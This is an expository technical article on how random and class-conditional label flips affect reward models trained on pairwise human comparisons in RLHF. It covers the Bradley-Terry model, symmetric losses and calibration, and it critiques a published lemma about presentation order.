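# Random label flips in pairwise preference learning: what learning theory guarantees and what holds for human comparisons

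## What are random label flips, and what does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. AI developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to produce responses that people prefer. The reward model scores responses in place of people, who could not grade every response generated during training. It learns from comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training adjusts the network until it mostly scores the picked responses above the rejected ones.

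Some comparison labels are wrong, for example because an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. The simplest mathematical model of such mistakes is the random label flip, which reverses each correct label with a fixed probability ε, called the flip rate. Learning theorists have studied such errors since the 1980s, and their results are encouraging. How far those results apply to reward models depends on what a comparison label records.

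### How comparisons become scores

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe the usual way to build a preference dataset. Researchers draw a prompt from a collection, sample two responses from a language model that has already had a first round of fine-tuning, and ask a human labeller which is better. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Some interfaces allow more than two answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a learning program's behaviour and also let them call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and incomparable pairs were excluded. The theory of label flips mostly ignores ties.

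To get from picks to scores one needs a rule that connects them, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a positive "strength" s for each item. An item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as s = exp(r), where the reward r can be any number, gives

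P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1, their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so A wins with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the reward gap Δ = r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a constant has been added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

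*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives one set of assumptions under which choices are random and follow the Bradley-Terry rule. Each response has a single true utility. Each annotator sees that utility through a personal bias and always picks the response that looks better. The randomness comes from which annotator is assigned the pair. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses must follow a logistic distribution, independently from pair to pair. If it follows a standard normal distribution instead, a utility gap of 1 gives the better response a 0.84 probability of being chosen, rather than 0.73. The function that turns a utility gap into a probability is called the link function, and σ is only one option.

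### Reward modelling as classification

Training a reward model on comparisons is also a binary classification problem, the task of sorting inputs into two classes, so theorems about mislabelled examples apply to it. The input is the pair (A, B), and the label y is +1 if A won and −1 if B won. Write r for the true reward, which nobody observes, and r̂ for the network's learned scores. The classifier is the sign of r̂(A) − r̂(B). Unlike with ordinary inputs, swapping the two responses in a pair changes the sign of both the label and the score difference. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property extensively.

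The margin z = y(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) is positive when the scores agree with the label and negative when they contradict it. A loss function ℓ(z) assigns a penalty to each margin. Bradley-Terry reward models use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), which is small for large positive margins and grows roughly linearly as the margin becomes more negative. The risk of a reward function is its expected loss over all the pairs and labels that the annotation process could produce, and the risk minimiser is the reward function with the lowest risk. Training has only a finite sample, so it minimises the average loss on that sample.

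In the pair with a true gap of 1, A wins 73% of the time. If the learned gap is also 1, the loss is 0.313 when the label favours A and 1.313 when it favours B, which averages to 0.582. The average loss is 0.693 for a learned gap of 0. It is 0.665 for a learned gap of 2, because the 27% of labels that favour B now each add a larger loss. The average loss is lowest when the learned gap is exactly 1. With enough clean Bradley-Terry labels, minimising the logistic loss therefore recovers the size of the gap as well as its sign.

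For many purposes, knowing the sign of the reward difference would be enough. A learned reward is rank-preserving if r̂(A) > r̂(B) whenever r(A) > r(B), even if the sizes of the gaps change. Sun and colleagues argue that such a reward is enough to pick the best of several responses, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the top response on top. Nishimori and colleagues prove a weaker result for reinforcement learning. If training optimises a rank-preserving reward with the customary penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimal model has a higher expected true reward than the starting model, provided that the starting model could produce every response and the responses are not all equally good. The size of the improvement still depends on the gaps.

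In a reward-modelling dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so there is no second label for the same pair to offset a mistaken one. Any averaging out of label errors has to happen across different pairs, through the features that the network uses to score them all. In contrast, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models in a public chatbot arena, where users vote on pairs of competing models, so each model appears in about 26,000 comparisons on average.

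### Three ways for labels to be wrong

The random-flip model dates from Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first study of it in learning theory. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, a thorough search of each traveller supplies the label, but occasionally a search misses a stash, or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. Formally, the model draws each example at random and independently reverses its correct label with a fixed probability that is the same for every example.

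Angluin and Laird require the flip rate ε to be below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the opposite of the correct rule. For any rate below one half, Angluin and Laird show that if the set of candidate rules is finite, the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy examples is approximately correct with high probability, given enough examples. The number of examples needed grows as ε approaches one half, but only polynomially in 1/(1 − 2ε).

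This result depends on the flips being random. Angluin and Laird contrast it with one by Michael Kearns and Ming Li for errors that an adversary places where they do the most damage. In that setting, for a wide class of problems, no algorithm can succeed once the share of corrupted examples reaches the error rate tolerated in the learned rule. For example, 5% malicious errors can prevent a learner from finding a rule that is 95% accurate, while 40% random flips would only require it to collect more examples.

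Human error need be neither perfectly random nor malicious, and three noise models cover the ground between.

- Symmetric noise flips all pairs at one rate, whichever response is better. An annotator whose finger slips on one pair in twenty, regardless of what the pair contains, produces symmetric noise with ε = 0.05.
- Class-conditional noise has one rate for pairs in which the first response is better and another for pairs in which the second is. An annotator who sometimes picks the first response without reading the second goes wrong only when the second is better.
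- Pair-dependent noise has a rate that varies with the content of the two responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such a labeller will often reverse a pair that sets a confident error against a hesitant correct answer, and may judge other pairs perfectly well.

A real bias can easily be misclassified among these types of noise. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate class-conditional noise with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to that of the older GPT-3.5, regardless of quality. This fits the definition only if the dataset always stores the GPT-4 response in the same position. If the order is shuffled, the error depends on which system wrote which response, which is a property of the pair. The example also violates their theorem's requirement that both flip rates be below one half. The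 annotator reverses the label of every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better, so the flip rate for that class is 1.

### Choice randomness is not a flip

In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with a gap of 1 receives a label for the worse response 27% of the time without anyone making a mistake in recording it. This is choice randomness. The logistic loss expects it and even depends on it, since the share of labels that go the other way is what tells the network how close the two responses are. A flip comes afterwards and reverses whatever the draw produced. If p is the probability that A wins before flipping, the probability afterwards is

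p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.73 and ε = 0.1, p̃ is about 0.68.

Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model with the Bradley-Terry rule and separately assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Half of these random answers would match the answer drawn from the Bradley-Terry rule, so the assumption is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

The two kinds of noise also differ in how their effects change with the size of the gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the noise in simulated labels through a temperature, a number that divides every gap before σ applies. If the labeller gets a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%, and a flip rate of 18.75% would have the same effect. On a pair with twice the gap, the labeller starts at 98.8% correct. Doubling the temperature lowers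 that to 90%, while the same flip rate lowers it to 80%. As the gap grows further, the effect of temperature fades, but flips cap accuracy at 81.25% however obvious the better response is.

You cannot be sure from a single label whether it was flipped or is an ordinary Bradley-Terry draw. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a judge who knows the true rewards and must guess from one label whether it was flipped, when flips and non-flips are equally likely beforehand. The best possible guess is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|Δ|)), which is 27% at a reward gap of 1 and about 5% at a gap of 3. When flips are rarer, with ε = 0.1, only 23% of the labels that favour the worse response at a gap of 1 are flips, and the rest are ordinary draws. At a gap of 5, 94% are flips.

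### What a "noise rate" counts

Researchers define flips relative to one of two baselines. Chowdhury and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, draw a preference from the Bradley-Terry model and then flip it with probability ε. Others start from the true order, in which the response with the higher reward always wins, and count every departure from it as a flip. The customs official's labels fit this second definition, since a traveller either is a smuggler or is not. So does the noiseless setting in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which uses a large reward model as a simulated annotator that always labels the response it scores higher as preferred.

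From here on, ε always means the rate at which flips reverse a Bradley-Terry draw. A reported noise rate may instead count every label that disagrees with the true order. When Aouad and colleagues replaced their noiseless labels with Bradley-Terry draws from the same rewards, 33.6% of 300,000 labels changed. The noise rate measured against the true order is therefore 33.6%, but ε is zero because they added no flips. Flipping a random tenth of those labels would raise the disagreement with the true order only to 36.9%, because some flips would correct labels that already contradicted it. The "annotation error rates" of 5% to 38% in the experiments of Sun and colleagues also come entirely from choice randomness, which they produced by multiplying the reward gap by factors from 10 down to 0.5.

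Under both ways of counting, a noise rate of 50% means completely random preferences. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao et al., 2024) reports its results by noise rate and describes 50% this way. Below 50%, the same percentage can describe very different data, depending on which way of counting is used.

The claim examined here has two parts. The first is that random flips preserve the correct ranking: for ε below one half and a suitable loss (which losses qualify is a separate question), the reward function that minimises the risk on flipped labels is still rank-preserving. The second is that flips mainly shrink the effective sample size, meaning the number of clean comparisons that would be as informative as the noisy ones. Both parts depend on the flips being random. How often people agree when they compare responses is some evidence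 of whether they are.

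## Why do random flips leave the correct order in place?

Random flips pull every preference probability towards one half, but never past it. A little algebra shows this. The probability that A wins after flipping is

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

p̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so p̃ is above one half exactly when p is. In the Bradley-Terry model, p is above one half exactly when A has the higher reward. So the better response still gets most of the labels that the annotation process would produce for the pair. The same argument holds for any link function that increases with the reward gap and equals one half at a gap of zero.

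| Reward gap | p | p̃ at ε = 0.1 | p̃ at ε = 0.2 | p̃ at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

At a flip rate of 0.4, a response that would otherwise win 95% of the time wins 59% of the time, and one that would win 55% wins 51%. Both still win more than half the time, so the correct order remains, although it takes many more labels to detect a lead of one percentage point above 50% than a lead of five.

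The line is increasing, so a pair with a higher p than another pair also has a higher p̃. It also passes through the point where both probabilities are one half, so the majority choice in each pair stays the same. Under class-conditional noise, the line is still increasing but usually no longer passes through that point.

### Unequal flip rates move the crossing point

Write ε₊ for the rate at which flips reverse a correct label of +1, and ε₋ for the rate at which they reverse a correct label of −1. An input whose correct label is +1 with probability p then receives the label +1 with probability

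p̃ = ε₋ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)p.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use this line to work out which learning goals can still be met despite such noise. The line slopes upward whenever the two flip rates add up to less than 1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives an equivalent condition and describes it as meaning that, "in a certain sense", most labels are correct on average. That average gives the two classes equal weight, so the condition can hold even when most labels are wrong. For example, if flips reverse 70% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones, and 95% of the inputs are positive, then about two thirds of all labels are wrong, but the line still slopes upward.

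Angluin and Laird's example of a customs official shows what goes wrong with the crossing point. Suppose that searches miss 40% of smugglers and never incriminate an innocent traveller. With smugglers as the positive class, ε₊ is 0.4, ε₋ is 0, and p̃ = 0.6p. If four travellers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 of being smugglers, judging by their appearance, their probabilities of being labelled smugglers are 0.12, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.54. An official who learns these label probabilities perfectly will rank the travellers in the right order. But if the official stops only those above one half, the second and third travellers will pass, although both are more likely than not to be smuggling. The official will make the same mistake with anyone whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.83.

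The official would need to lower the threshold to 0.3 to classify them correctly. In general, Menon and colleagues show that the correct threshold on noisy probabilities is (1 − ε₊ + ε₋)/2, which equals one half only if the two flip rates are equal.

### Why AUC and balanced error are immune

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a scoring function gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on a fixed threshold. Class-conditional noise preserves the order of the probabilities, so the best possible ordering is the same before and after the noise.

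Menon and colleagues prove something stronger, which also covers imperfect scoring functions. Let α be the share of true negatives among the inputs labelled positive, and β the share of true positives among those labelled negative. Then

noisy AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β)/2.

We can check the formula by drawing one input labelled positive and one labelled negative, then averaging over the possible cases. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right, and the input labelled positive scores higher with probability equal to the clean AUC. With probability αβ, both labels are wrong, and it scores higher with probability 1 minus the clean AUC. If only one label is wrong, both inputs belong to the same class, and the input labelled positive is equally likely to score higher or lower.

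If 200 of 1,000 travellers are smugglers and searches miss 80 of them, then 880 travellers are labelled innocent and 9% of those are smugglers. A scoring function with a clean AUC of 0.90 then has a noisy AUC of 0.86, and one with a clean AUC of 0.80 has a noisy AUC of 0.77. The noise lowers both values, but it can't change which of any two functions has the higher AUC, because the formula is the same increasing line for every scoring function.

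The balanced error is the average of the error rate on positives and the error rate on negatives. It is useful when one class is rare. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, give the example of a classifier that always predicts "positive" on data that are 99% positive. It has an ordinary error of 1% but a balanced error of 50%. Balanced error obeys the same formula as AUC, so the noise doesn't change its minimiser either. Menon and colleagues credit this result for class-conditional noise to Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell in 1998.

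Balanced error is immune even though it involves a threshold, because the threshold moves with the noise. The classifier with the lowest balanced error predicts "positive" for inputs whose probability is above the overall share of positives. At customs, the noise changes each probability p to p̃ = 0.6p, so the threshold falls from 0.2, the share of smugglers, to 0.12, the share of travellers labelled smugglers. A traveller who was above the threshold before the noise is therefore still above it afterwards. Ordinary error always uses a threshold of one half, so it lacks this protection unless the flip rates are equal. Menon and colleagues show that, if the noise and the share of positives can be arbitrary, balanced error is essentially the only classification measure that one can optimise without knowing anything about them.

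These results are about the number of mistakes, but training minimises a smoother loss. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that with most losses, flipped labels add terms that can move the minimiser.

Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents*, faced the threshold problem in practice. They wanted to identify documents on a given topic using only a few keywords and unlabelled text. They labelled the documents most similar to the keywords as positive and the rest as negative, trained a scoring function to maximise AUC on these unreliable labels, and then had to choose a threshold for the scores. The default threshold failed, but accuracy improved greatly when they set the threshold so that the share of documents classified as positive matched the known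 share in the data. Their theory assumes that the labelling mistakes within each class are random, but keyword matching's mistakes are not, since the documents it wrongly includes are those that happen to use the topic's vocabulary.

### Swapping the responses restores the balance

A reward model cannot move its threshold in this way, because it predicts the winner from the sign of r̂(A) − r̂(B), which fixes the threshold at zero. Noise that moves the crossing point away from one half is therefore a danger for pairs. It helps that every pair can appear in two orders.

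An annotator who picks the first response without reading on 40% of pairs, and judges properly on the rest, never flips a label that should go to the first response but flips 40% of those that should go to the second. If +1 means that the first response wins, then ε₊ is 0 and ε₋ is 0.4. Suppose that A is worse than B by a reward gap of 1, so that A should win 27% of the time. If A comes first, it wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.56, and most labels favor the worse response. If B comes first, B wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.84, and A wins with probability 0.16. The first response wins most of the time in either order, but B wins more often when it comes first than A does.

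If a coin toss decides the order, A wins with probability (0.56 + 0.16)/2 = 0.36. This is the number in the table above for a gap of −1 and a symmetric flip rate of 0.2, and the match is exact. For any two rates, A's chance of winning is ε₋ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)p when it comes first and ε₊ + (1 − ε₊ − ε₋)p when it comes second. The average is

p̃ = ε̄ + (1 − 2ε̄)p, with ε̄ = (ε₊ + ε₋)/2.

Random presentation order thus turns class-conditional noise into symmetric noise at the average of the two rates. Only that average has to be below one half. An annotator who blindly picks the first response on 80% of pairs has an ε₋ of 0.8, yet in random order the combined flip rate is 0.4 and the better response still wins most labels. (Whether human annotators favour a position is an empirical matter for later.)

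### What the published proof leaves out

Nishimori and colleagues state this reduction as their Lemma 1. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first response should be labeled as preferred. For any score that changes sign when the responses are swapped, they claim that the risk under class-conditional noise equals the risk under symmetric noise at the rate πε₊ + (1 − π)ε₋. When the order is random, π is one half and the rate is the average just derived. But the lemma allows any π and doesn't require random order.

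Their proof has two steps. The first shows that swapping the responses in any set of pairs, and reversing their labels to match, leaves the risk unchanged. This is correct, because the margin y(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) is the same after both changes. In the second step, they imagine tossing a coin for each pair and swapping the pair in this way if the coin comes up heads. They calculate that the first response is then the correct choice in half of the pairs, and that the flip rate is πε₊ + (1 − π)ε₋ for both labels.

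The second step computes an average over the whole dataset, but symmetric noise requires each pair to have the same flip rate. Swapping a pair after the annotator has labelled it can't change how likely the annotator was to get it wrong, so pairs in the reliable class keep their low flip rate and pairs in the unreliable class keep their high one. If the two classes contain different sorts of pairs, the flips remain concentrated on one sort.

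An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an interface always displays the longer response first. The longer response is better in 40% of pairs, and the shorter one is better in 60%. The gaps in quality are so large that an annotator who reads both responses always picks the better one. The annotator is the same as before, so flips never affect pairs where the longer response is better and reverse 40% of labels where the shorter one is. These rates depend only on which position holds the better response, and both are below one half, as Nishimori and colleagues require. The average flip rate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

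Suppose a reward model's scores can depend only on response length. It can either score longer responses higher, which is right for the first group, or score shorter ones higher, which is right for the second. The table gives the share of labels that each choice contradicts.

| Reward model prefers | Correct labels | Labels with the longer response always first | Symmetric flips at 0.24, as in Lemma 1 | Labels with random order |
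|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | 60% | 36% | 55% | 56% |
| Shorter responses | 40% | 64% | 45% | 44% |

Preferring shorter responses does better on correct labels, but preferring longer responses looks much better on the labels this annotator produces, so minimising the risk would select the preference for longer responses. The annotator's habit of picking the first response shows up in the labels as a preference for length. Lemma 1 predicts the percentages in the third column, which favour the correct choice but do not match these labels.

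This happens because the two groups have different weights. If flips never affect a pair, getting it wrong rather than right adds 1 expected disagreement with the label. If flips reverse the pair's label 40% of the time, it adds only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The first group therefore counts for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second for 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The weights 1 and 0.2 apply to any symmetric loss, meaning one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. With random order, both groups have a flip rate of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6, so the larger group counts for more.

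This also undermines the proposition Nishimori and colleagues derive from the lemma, that under a symmetric loss, a reward function with a lower risk than another on noisy labels also has a lower risk on correct ones. In the example, the opposite happens. They acknowledge assuming that the noise does not depend on the particular pair, but that caveat does not cover the problem, because the flip rate here depends only on which position holds the better response.

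A more capable reward model would avoid this problem because it could learn that length matters differently in the two groups. It would still misrank some close pairs. In the earlier example with a gap of 1, if A came first 90% of the time, it would win about 52% of labels despite being the worse response. A model that could represent any reward function would then rank A above B. Each pair therefore has to appear in both orders equally often.

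Nishimori and colleagues also check the lemma in a simulation. They draw pairs of numbers so that the first is larger in 80% of pairs, and they label the larger number as preferred. They then flip labels with probability 0.5 when the second number is larger and never otherwise, which gives an average flip rate of 0.1. Their plots for several losses show the same risk before and after random swapping, which confirms the first step of the proof. Testing the second step would require comparing these data with data in which 10% of all labels are flipped at random.

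The missing condition is that presentation order must be independent of what the responses contain. An interface satisfies this if it tosses a fair coin to order each pair before the annotator sees it. Shuffling the dataset afterwards does not help, because it leaves the risk unchanged by the first step of the proof. Many datasets don't record the order in which the annotator saw the responses. They store the winner first, so the recorded label is always +1. Measured by stored position, the flip rates are then 0 when the first response is truly better and 1 when the second is, however careful the annotators were.

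### An annotator who favours one model

Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't help with the annotator in Nishimori and colleagues' illustration, who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. Suppose that GPT-4's response is better in 80% of pairs. The annotator is then wrong 20% of the time, whether the better response comes first or second. Measured by position, these errors look exactly like symmetric noise with a flip rate of 0.2.

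For individual pairs, though, the flip rate is still 0 where GPT-4 did better and 1 where GPT-3.5 did better. Swapping the order of the responses cancels out a bias towards the first position, because the annotator's choice changes with the order. It doesn't help here, because this annotator picks the same response in either order. In the weighting used above, a flip rate of 1 gives a weight of 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, so the reward model lowers its risk by getting those pairs wrong. If it can tell the two models' responses apart, it will learn to prefer GPT-4's responses even where they are worse, and more labels from the same annotator will reinforce this error.

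## Which loss functions keep the correct ranking when labels are flipped?

Random flips leave the better response with the majority of the labels in every pair, so a reward model that could fit each pair separately would still rank them correctly. But a real reward model scores all responses with one set of weights, and changing the weights to fit some pairs better makes the fit worse for others. Training therefore favors the reward function with the lowest total loss across all pairs. Flips change the losses, so they can change which reward function that is.

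### Four pairs that defeat convex losses

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adding one rule at a time to lower a total loss. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio (2010) study boosting with convex losses (those whose slope never decreases as the margin grows) that fall towards zero at large positive margins, such as the logistic loss. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they construct a dataset that the booster learns from clean labels but classifies no better than a coin toss when trained on flipped ones. Stopping training early or limiting the total weight of the votes doesn't prevent this.

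The dataset has four examples, two of them identical. Each can be read as a pair of responses with two features each, where the reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. The table lists the better response's features minus the worse response's, with Long and Servedio's coordinates scaled up to whole numbers. Before any labels are flipped, the better response wins every comparison.

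| Pair | Difference in feature 1 | Difference in feature 2 | Learned reward gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Third and fourth | 1 | −1 | −0.05 |

Feature 1 alone ranks all four pairs correctly. With clean labels, the logistic loss falls towards zero as the weight on that feature grows, so training finds a correct ranking. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the expected loss is lowest at weights of 0.082 and 0.130, which put two of the four pairs in the wrong order.

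The problem starts with the first pair, which differs so much in feature 1 that a flipped label would produce a very large loss if that feature had much weight. Training therefore keeps that weight small and has to reduce the losses on the other three pairs through feature 2. The second pair, with a difference of 5 in feature 2, pushes that feature's weight up, while the third and fourth, with differences of only 1 each, push it down.

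This dataset shows that the learned ranking can be wrong even when most labels for every pair favor the better response. It has no choice randomness, so it does not test how the logistic loss behaves on Bradley-Terry data.

### Symmetric losses

The remedy is a symmetric loss. Write K for its constant sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). Take a pair with margin z, measured against the label it had before flipping. Its expected loss after flipping is

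(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK,

and averaging over all pairs gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + εK.

When ε is below one half, noisy risk increases linearly with clean risk, so a reward function with lower clean risk than another also has lower noisy risk, however limited the set of candidates is. This holds without anyone needing to know the value of ε. Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) credit Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015) with proving that symmetry is sufficient for this kind of robustness.

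With any other loss, the same calculation leaves an extra term, ε times ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z), which varies with the margin. For the logistic loss, the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 20 at a margin of 20 or −20. The extra term therefore penalises large reward gaps whether they are right or wrong, which holds down the weight on feature 1 in Long and Servedio's dataset. With a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss and a flip rate of 20%, a model that ranks their four pairs correctly by wide margins has a noisy risk of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for one that gets two of them wrong by wide margins.

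The guarantee is only that flips don't change which candidate has the lowest expected loss. If the set of candidates is limited, the best one on clean labels may still rank some pairs wrongly, and training on flipped labels will then reproduce those mistakes.

### The price of symmetry

The table compares the three symmetric losses in common use with the logistic loss. The slopes show how strongly a pair influences the model's scores during training.

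| Loss | ℓ(z) | ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(z)) | 1 | −0.25 | −0.002 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | not constant | −0.5 | −0.998 |

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) for some constant K. If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ must be a straight line. Any sloping line eventually drops below zero, so a useful symmetric loss must be either nonconvex or unbounded below. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed the unhinged loss, which is convex but unbounded below. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem covers only losses that stay above zero. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proposed the barrier hinge loss, which is convex and never negative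 but satisfies the symmetry condition only for some values of z.

The unhinged loss has no lower bound, so multiplying all scores by ten can always lower the risk further, and training needs some limit on the scores. A worse problem is that a flexible reward model with bounded scores ends up giving nearly every response either the highest score or the lowest, and it can't order the responses within each group. This happens because the loss on a pair is 1 − y(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), which makes the risk linear in each response's score. The risk therefore always falls when the model raises the score of a response that wins more comparisons than it loses, or lowers the score of one that loses more than it wins.

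The sigmoid and ramp losses stay between 0 and 1, so one mislabelled pair can add at most 1 to the total loss. However, they are not convex, so training may settle at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They are also nearly or completely flat at large negative margins. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that this flatness is an advantage, because badly misranked pairs are often mislabelled and the logistic loss gives those pairs the most weight. Their loss isn't symmetric and requires an assumed flip rate, but it also flattens at large negative margins. At an assumed rate of 20%, it is steepest at a margin of −0.69 and becomes flatter on both sides.

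However, the flatness also means that a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks very wrongly gets as little weight as a mislabelled one. This is less of a problem at the start of training if the scores are close together, because every pair is then still on the sloped part of the loss. But a pair that the model pushes far in the wrong direction early on may stay there.

All three losses also discard the size of the gap. Under the sigmoid loss, the expected loss keeps falling as the learned gap grows, whether A wins 55% or 95% of the labels in a pair, so minimising it makes the gap grow without limit in both cases. Under the ramp loss, any gap of at least 1 minimises the expected loss. With these losses, unlike the logistic loss, we cannot recover the preference probability from the minimiser.

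### When the lowest risk means the correct ranking

A loss must also favour the correct order. The loss 1 + z is symmetric too, but minimising it would rank everything backwards. The extra requirement, called classification calibration, is that for a single pair with p ≠ 1/2, the learned gap that minimises the expected loss has the same sign as p − 1/2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss is calibrated exactly when its lowest value over positive margins is below its lowest value over zero and negative margins. All three losses in the table meet this condition.

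The sigmoid and ramp losses also limit the error rate when training stops short of the minimum. If a model's clean risk is 0.01 above the lowest possible, its error rate is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible. Flips loosen this bound. At a flip rate of 0.4, an excess of 0.01 in the noisy risk corresponds to an excess of 0.05 in the clean risk, so the error rate can be up to 0.10 above the lowest possible.

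Nishimori and colleagues apply calibration to rewards, proving that the reward function with the lowest risk under a calibrated loss is rank-preserving. They assume a finite set of responses, labels that favour the better response in every pair, and a positive probability of drawing any pair. They also assume that training finds the exact minimiser among all possible reward functions, which takes unlimited data. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not fully extend to finite samples.

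The theorem is true for the sigmoid and ramp losses but too general as stated. Calibration concerns the best gap for one pair on its own, while a reward model must produce the gaps for all pairs from one list of scores. With the sigmoid and ramp losses, the pairs don't conflict, because multiplying the true rewards by a large enough number brings every pair's expected loss to its minimum or as close as desired. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), they do conflict, because the expected loss for a pair whose labels go both ways is lowest at a gap of exactly 1. Three responses can't all be exactly 1 apart, so no list of scores minimises the loss for every pair, and the one with the lowest total loss may misrank the responses. In their 2021 review, Charoenphakdee and colleagues mention a related failure, that the hinge loss is calibrated but doesn't guarantee the best AUC.

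The unhinged loss fails too, since it gives the same score to responses that differ in quality. If some pairs are much more common than others, it can also rank a worse response above a better one. Suppose that A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, and that nearly all comparisons set A against B or C against D. Then B mostly loses and C mostly wins, so the minimiser gives C the top score and B the bottom one. More data or clean labels wouldn't change this.

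### From a correct ranking to a better model

Suppose now that the learned reward r̂ is rank-preserving. Reinforcement learning maximises r̂ minus the customary penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model's distribution of responses from the starting model's. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each response a by the factor

w(a) = exp(r̂(a)/β) / Z,

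where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Under the starting model, w averages 1, so the change in expected true reward is

E₀[r·w] − E₀[r] = Cov₀(r, w),

where the subscript means that the starting model generates the responses. A response with a higher true reward also has a higher factor, so the covariance is positive unless all responses are equally good. This is the improvement theorem of Nishimori and colleagues. They give the covariance argument for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log w(a) as the model's implicit reward for a response, and puts the difference between two such rewards into the loss.

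The theorem guarantees an improvement, but the result can still fall well short of the best one. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 1%, 69% and 30%. Their true rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 0, so the expected true reward starts at 0.701. Training on the true rewards raises it to 0.947, mostly by shifting probability from C to B. Training on a learned reward with the same ranking but gaps a hundredth as large raises it only to 0.705.

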